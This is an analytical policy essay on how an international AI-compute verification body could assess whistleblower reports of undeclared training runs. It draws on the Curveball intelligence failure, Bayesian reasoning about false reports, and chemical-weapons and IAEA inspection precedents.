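Suppose one of the 20 engineers in the invented case uses a private visit to report a run over the cap. The engineer says the run began in March on about 8,000 chips in Hall 3, which the developer has declared idle.

The body should first check whether the engineer is in a position to know this. Someone who trains models could know how many chips a run uses, whereas a canteen worker could only have heard it from somebody else. The official should therefore ask how the engineer learned each fact, and keep what the engineer saw separate from what others told them.

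The claim also has to be specific enough to test. Inspectors can check a claim that names a hall, a month and a number of chips, but not one that says only that "the company is cheating". Officials can also work out whether the details are technically possible. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach their draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At that rate 8,000 chips would need about a day and a half, so the engineer's story is possible, whereas eight chips could not have done it in four months.

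Next, the body must work out whether it can check the claim without revealing the engineer as the source. The safest evidence to check is the power readings and delivery papers it already holds, because the developer will not know that anyone is looking at them. If the body needs more, it can hide the request among others, as it would after a suspicious interview answer.

The last check is whether independent evidence supports the engineer's report. Evidence is independent if it would exist even if the engineer had made the story up. A power reading qualifies, but an account from a colleague who heard about the run from the engineer does not. Leaving this check until last lets the body reject a hopeless report before anyone outside its office learns of it.

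### What could support the report

| Evidence | What would support the report | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Hall 3 draws far more power than an idle hall would | Forbidden and permitted AI work look alike |
| Chip records | Hall 3 contains chips registered to another site | Sales records identify owners better than locations |
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment at a site with no declared data centre | Unreliable for small sites; little use inside a known one |
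| Other staff | A technician separately recalls repairs in Hall 3 | The technician may have heard the story from the engineer |
| Research files | Notes and logs describe the run | The state can delete them |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so 8,000 would draw about 10 megawatts. A meter would easily register that in a hall that is supposed to be idle.

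If the chips were in a hidden data centre instead, the body might have to rely on satellites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think satellite surveillance is reliable above about 10 megawatts but might fail below that, so a site with 8,000 chips is close to the limit. A clear picture of a large data centre proves little by itself, because about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. With a report, analysts would know which building to examine. The lack of a power line would not rule the building out, because the reactors on some warships could power a site of this size many times over.

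Chip records have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. The 8,000 chips in the invented case are less than 0.2 per cent of the 4.5 million untraced chips. Finding their serial numbers in the wrong hall would therefore be much stronger evidence than failing to find a record of them.

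Scher suggests searching researchers' files and computers as well, because people who run experiments usually keep notes. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve each warrant. These searches should work against a company that is deceiving its government, but a government that ordered the work itself would probably learn of the warrant in time to delete the files.

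### Curveball

The informant known as "Curveball" told a specific and technically plausible story, and American intelligence agencies believed it without properly doing the other checks. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, left Iraq in 1999 and went to Germany. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories that Iraq used to make biological weapons out of inspectors' sight. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

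The DIA's human intelligence service saw its job as passing on information and never tried to verify that he had had the access he claimed. It could not question him directly, because the Germans said he would refuse to speak to Americans. Official inquiries later found a series of missed warnings.

| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met him briefly and found that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none | Analysts discounted the official's concerns |
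| 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA analysts knew, but the agency did not tell analysts elsewhere |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly used | Analysts set this aside, and guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | Analysts still trusted his technical detail |
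| Autumn 2002 | A German official privately told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator | CIA officials disagree about how far this warning travelled |
| January 2003 | A CIA office abroad warned that nobody had been able to verify his information | His claims stayed in a speech to the United Nations |

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories to several sources, but these were an informant code-named Curveball and three other people who had each provided one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified one of the three as a fabricator that May but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Another of the three took back his story in 2003.

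The buildings Curveball described were where he said they were, which seemed to confirm his account. A CIA officer objected in December 2002 that this showed only that Curveball had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work at the site. The analyst who believed Curveball won the argument. When years of UN searches turned up no mobile laboratories, a CIA memo described this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

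On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the claims to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, notes that both main official US inquiries traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, says he did not know before the speech that a likely fabricator had supplied some of the material, though a colleague remembers warning him. McLaughlin says he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known.

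Nobody spoke to Curveball's former supervisors until after the invasion. They told investigators that they had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records placed him outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident that killed 12 people. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, analysts who had urged the CIA to admit that he had duped it lost their jobs.

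Checking his employment would have been difficult before the war, but the satellite images were available in 2001. The American agencies could also have refused to rely on a man they were not allowed to question. A verification body should refuse to rely on any serious accusation if it cannot question the source. It should also have a separate team argue against each report, and let that team send its doubts in writing to the decision-makers. Every assessment should list the reports behind it, so that withdrawing a report automatically flags every assessment that relied on it.

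### Mistakes, inventions and planted reports

Many wrong reports will come from honest people who saw something real and misunderstood it. For example, Hall 3 may be busy because the developer moved a permitted project there and forgot to update the declaration. Asking the developer would settle this, and the engineer who reported it should keep full protection.

Others will invent a violation for money or a visa. A CIA officer noticed that Curveball became less cooperative once he no longer needed help with resettlement. The CIA later suspected that he had lied to get asylum, although in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. But a wish for asylum is poor evidence of lying, since an honest engineer in danger would want it too. The reward rules described earlier reduce the temptation to lie, and officials can test the person on unpublished,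 everyday details of the job.

A rival state can defeat that test if its spies supply the details. It might plant a report to provoke an inspection that exposes secrets, or to halt a competitor's work. Meeting the person face to face and asking about matters unrelated to the allegation both make such deception harder. The body should be especially careful with documents. In early 2003 the IAEA quickly recognised that papers about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The papers had forged signatures and misspelled words, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. American agencies had had access to the papers since October 2002 but had not examined them properly.

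A forger with current AI tools would probably avoid such errors. The body should therefore give more weight to records that a neutral party has held since their creation, such as a foreign supplier's invoices. If the body can show that a state planted a report, it should treat that as a violation of the agreement, because otherwise a rival would risk nothing by trying.

### How far should a report change the body's mind?

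Suppose that 5 per cent of developers are cheating, and that each year a cheating developer has a 30 per cent chance of being reported and an honest one has a 3 per cent chance. A cheating developer with 20 engineers would have about a 30 per cent chance of being reported if each engineer had a chance of just under 2 per cent of reporting it.

Out of 1,000 developers, 50 would be cheating and 15 of those would face a report. Of the 950 honest developers, about 28 would face one too. The chance that a reported developer is cheating is therefore:

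(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 34%

Most reports in this example are false, even though a report is ten times more likely when there is a violation. If the body then finds independent evidence that is also ten times more likely in that case, such as the power reading, the chance of a violation rises to about 84 per cent. The same evidence leads to a very different conclusion if the starting figure is different.

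| Chance of a violation beforehand | After the report | After independent evidence as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

All of these inputs are invented. The body could eventually estimate the 3 per cent from reports about developers that it later cleared. The 30 per cent is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many violations go unreported.

How much a report raises the estimated chance of a violation depends heavily on the rate of false reports. If a rival's planted reports raised that rate from 3 to 15 per cent and nothing else changed, a report would raise the estimate only from 5 to about 10 per cent. A state that floods the body with false reports about its rival therefore also makes true reports less useful.

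The independence of reports matters just as much. Four independent reports, each ten times more likely if there was a violation than if there wasn't, would raise the probability of a violation from 5 to 99.8 per cent, while four versions of one person's story would raise it only to 34 per cent. American analysts made a mistake similar to counting one story four times when they described Curveball and three weak sources as several sources.

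An inspection that finds nothing should also lower the estimated chance of a violation. Suppose an inspection would find proof of 70 per cent of real violations. If it finds nothing after the engineer's report, the chance of a violation falls from 34 to 14 per cent. If an analyst instead treats an empty hall as proof of clever hiding, no inspection can disprove the suspicion.

The body then has to decide how sure it needs to be of a violation before it acts. If the parties think stopping a forbidden run is worth ten times the harm done by an unnecessary inspection, and the inspection would succeed, they should inspect whenever the chance of a violation is above 10 per cent. A false public accusation does more damage than an unnecessary inspection, so an accusation needs far stronger evidence.

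### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues set out five responses to evidence that suggests a violation without proving it. The mildest is a request for clarification. They cite arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts where the parties can settle misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a commission from the early 1970s. When American satellites spotted unexplained new silos at Soviet missile bases, the Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence supported this. But asking a developer about Hall 3 could prompt it to delete relevant records, which are easier to destroy than a concrete silo, so the body should secure copies first.

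In a focused investigation, the body applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious part of the developer's work. It might interview everyone assigned to three halls, including Hall 3, and test more of the chips. The IAEA does something similar when it remeasures a nuclear facility's entire inventory. Baker and colleagues add that the expense of this gives states a reason to keep their records in order. A focused investigation is probably the best response to a report with a 34 per cent chance of being true, because it produces new evidence and places little burden on an honest developer.

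If doubts remain, the body can use methods that the agreement would not normally allow. More people could read the developer's declarations, or an automated test that usually gives only a yes or no could release more detail. Even a few extra kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm, although copying a large model would take far more. Baker and colleagues would start with the developer's own staff and, if necessary, end with the body's inspectors reading the code, which they acknowledge would break confidentiality.

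A stronger step is a precautionary pause, in which the body demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip per hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere in their study, pausing 8,000 chips for ten days would cost about $3.8 million. Developers routinely save their progress during training, so an honest one could resume afterwards. Pausing a whole country's data centres would be very expensive, and it would not stop a training run on hidden chips. The parties should limit pauses to the hall under suspicion where possible, and compensate the developer if the suspicion proves unfounded. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any use of a verification tool that can enforce rules, which would make it harder for one rival to abuse a pause.

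The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability, meant to deter a state from splitting a serious violation into several small breaches, each too ambiguous to punish. But a state with a 34 per cent chance of being guilty is probably innocent, and a rival could plant reports to create a series of ambiguous incidents. Extra inspections would be a fairer penalty than fines or sanctions at this stage, because an honest state can use them to clear its name.

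A state may also refuse to cooperate with any of these steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so the body would not have to prove what the state was hiding. The rule should apply to governments and companies, but not to a frightened engineer who declines to talk.

### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry out the inspection. No state has requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

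States have seriously suspected chemical weapons violations without requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, and it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser.

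Governments have instead asked the OPCW for missions designed for each case, for example in Syria, Iraq and Britain. Some of these depend on the inspected state's cooperation. The OPCW (2026) describes a visit to a Syrian military base to see undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. It postponed the visit in 2025 because the site was not safe, and asked the Syrian authorities to guard the items until its staff arrived in January 2026. Other missions go to the country where an attack took place. Neither approach would work well for AI. A state hiding a training run will not guard the evidence for inspectors, and no victim can invite them to the scene, because all the evidence is in the violator's territory.

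| | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA special inspection | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any member | The IAEA | Any party, or the Executive Council |
| Who can stop it | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | The state can refuse, at the risk of referral to the Security Council | Any member of the Executive Council |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | None fixed | 24 hours after the council's decision |
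| Use | None | Rare | Not in force |

The draft's deadline is better suited to AI. Officials from another party could also watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it, although this would not stop anyone from deleting files. Inspectors would come from lists agreed in advance, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The voting rule for inspections is a serious weakness. The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. With only those two countries on the council, excluding both would leave nobody to vote, so an independent panel should make this decision too.

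The Convention is a worse model for what happens once inspectors are inside. It lets the inspected state cover equipment and log off computers to protect its secrets. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, but inspectors at a data centre need the computers themselves as evidence. An AI agreement would have to require the state to leave the chips and their logs untouched from the moment it receives notice of an inspection.

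Inspections also need practical preparation. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had no record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. An AI inspection with a 24-hour deadline could fail because an inspector lacked a visa. The body should settle these details before the agreement takes effect and inspect some randomly chosen sites every year. That would keep inspectors in practice, and a request for an inspection would no longer amount to an extraordinary accusation.

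### How the IAEA uses information from states

The IAEA has used intelligence from governments most successfully when it could check that intelligence against its own findings. In 1992 its analysis of samples from North Korea contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection, showed the photographs to its governing board and persuaded the board that something was wrong. North Korea never allowed the inspection, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

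The case against Iran was harder to make. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the IAEA documents about suspected weapons research. The IAEA could not give Iran copies of many of them, and Iran dismissed them as forgeries. A common rule of intelligence sharing forbids an agency to pass on what it receives without the original owner's permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest this rule for an AI agreement. In 2011 the IAEA judged the information credible overall. By then it came from more than ten states and agreed with what the IAEA had learned itself. But agreement between agencies can be misleading if they all rely on the same informant, so a verification body should ask each state whether its information has the same origin as another's.

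### Showing the evidence without exposing the source

The IAEA could show its board the North Korean photographs partly because they did not identify an informant. If the evidence is an engineer's account, the state may recognise who gave it. But secrecy protects liars as well as honest witnesses, because the accused state may be the only party that can show that a report is wrong. Iraq could have produced the record of Curveball's dismissal if it had known who was accusing it.

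The best solution is usually to use the report only to decide where to look. If an engineer tells the verification body to look at Hall 3, the body bases its accusation on the power readings and whatever inspectors find there. The state can then challenge that evidence without learning what prompted the search.

Even then, the body has to be careful about which details it quotes. Perhaps 120 people know that Hall 3 is busy, including technicians and guards, but only the 20 engineers know when the run started. If the body quotes the start date, it reduces the number of suspects from 120 to 20. A suspicious manager could also tell each engineer a slightly different chip count and see which one the inspectors repeat. The body should therefore quote only facts that many people know, and give numbers as ranges.

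Random inspections would also make it harder to tell which visits were prompted by a report. If the body carried out 20 inspections a year and chose 15 of the sites at random, three out of four visits would be unrelated to any report. The draft agreement does not allow this, because it requires credible information before each challenge inspection.

Sometimes the body will have to rely on what the engineer said. A small panel of experts from neutral countries could then see all the evidence, while the accused state receives a summary and a chance to reply. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a lawyer with security clearance argues for a person who is not allowed to see the secret evidence. After seeing it, the lawyer generally cannot discuss the case with that person, and so may miss an innocent explanation that only that person could give. An accused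 state that received only a summary would face the same disadvantage.

The body should consult the engineer before disclosing anything that could identify them, as they may want to leave the country with their family first. If the engineer refuses to allow the disclosure and inspectors find nothing, the body should keep the file open and watch for new evidence, without making a public accusation it cannot support.
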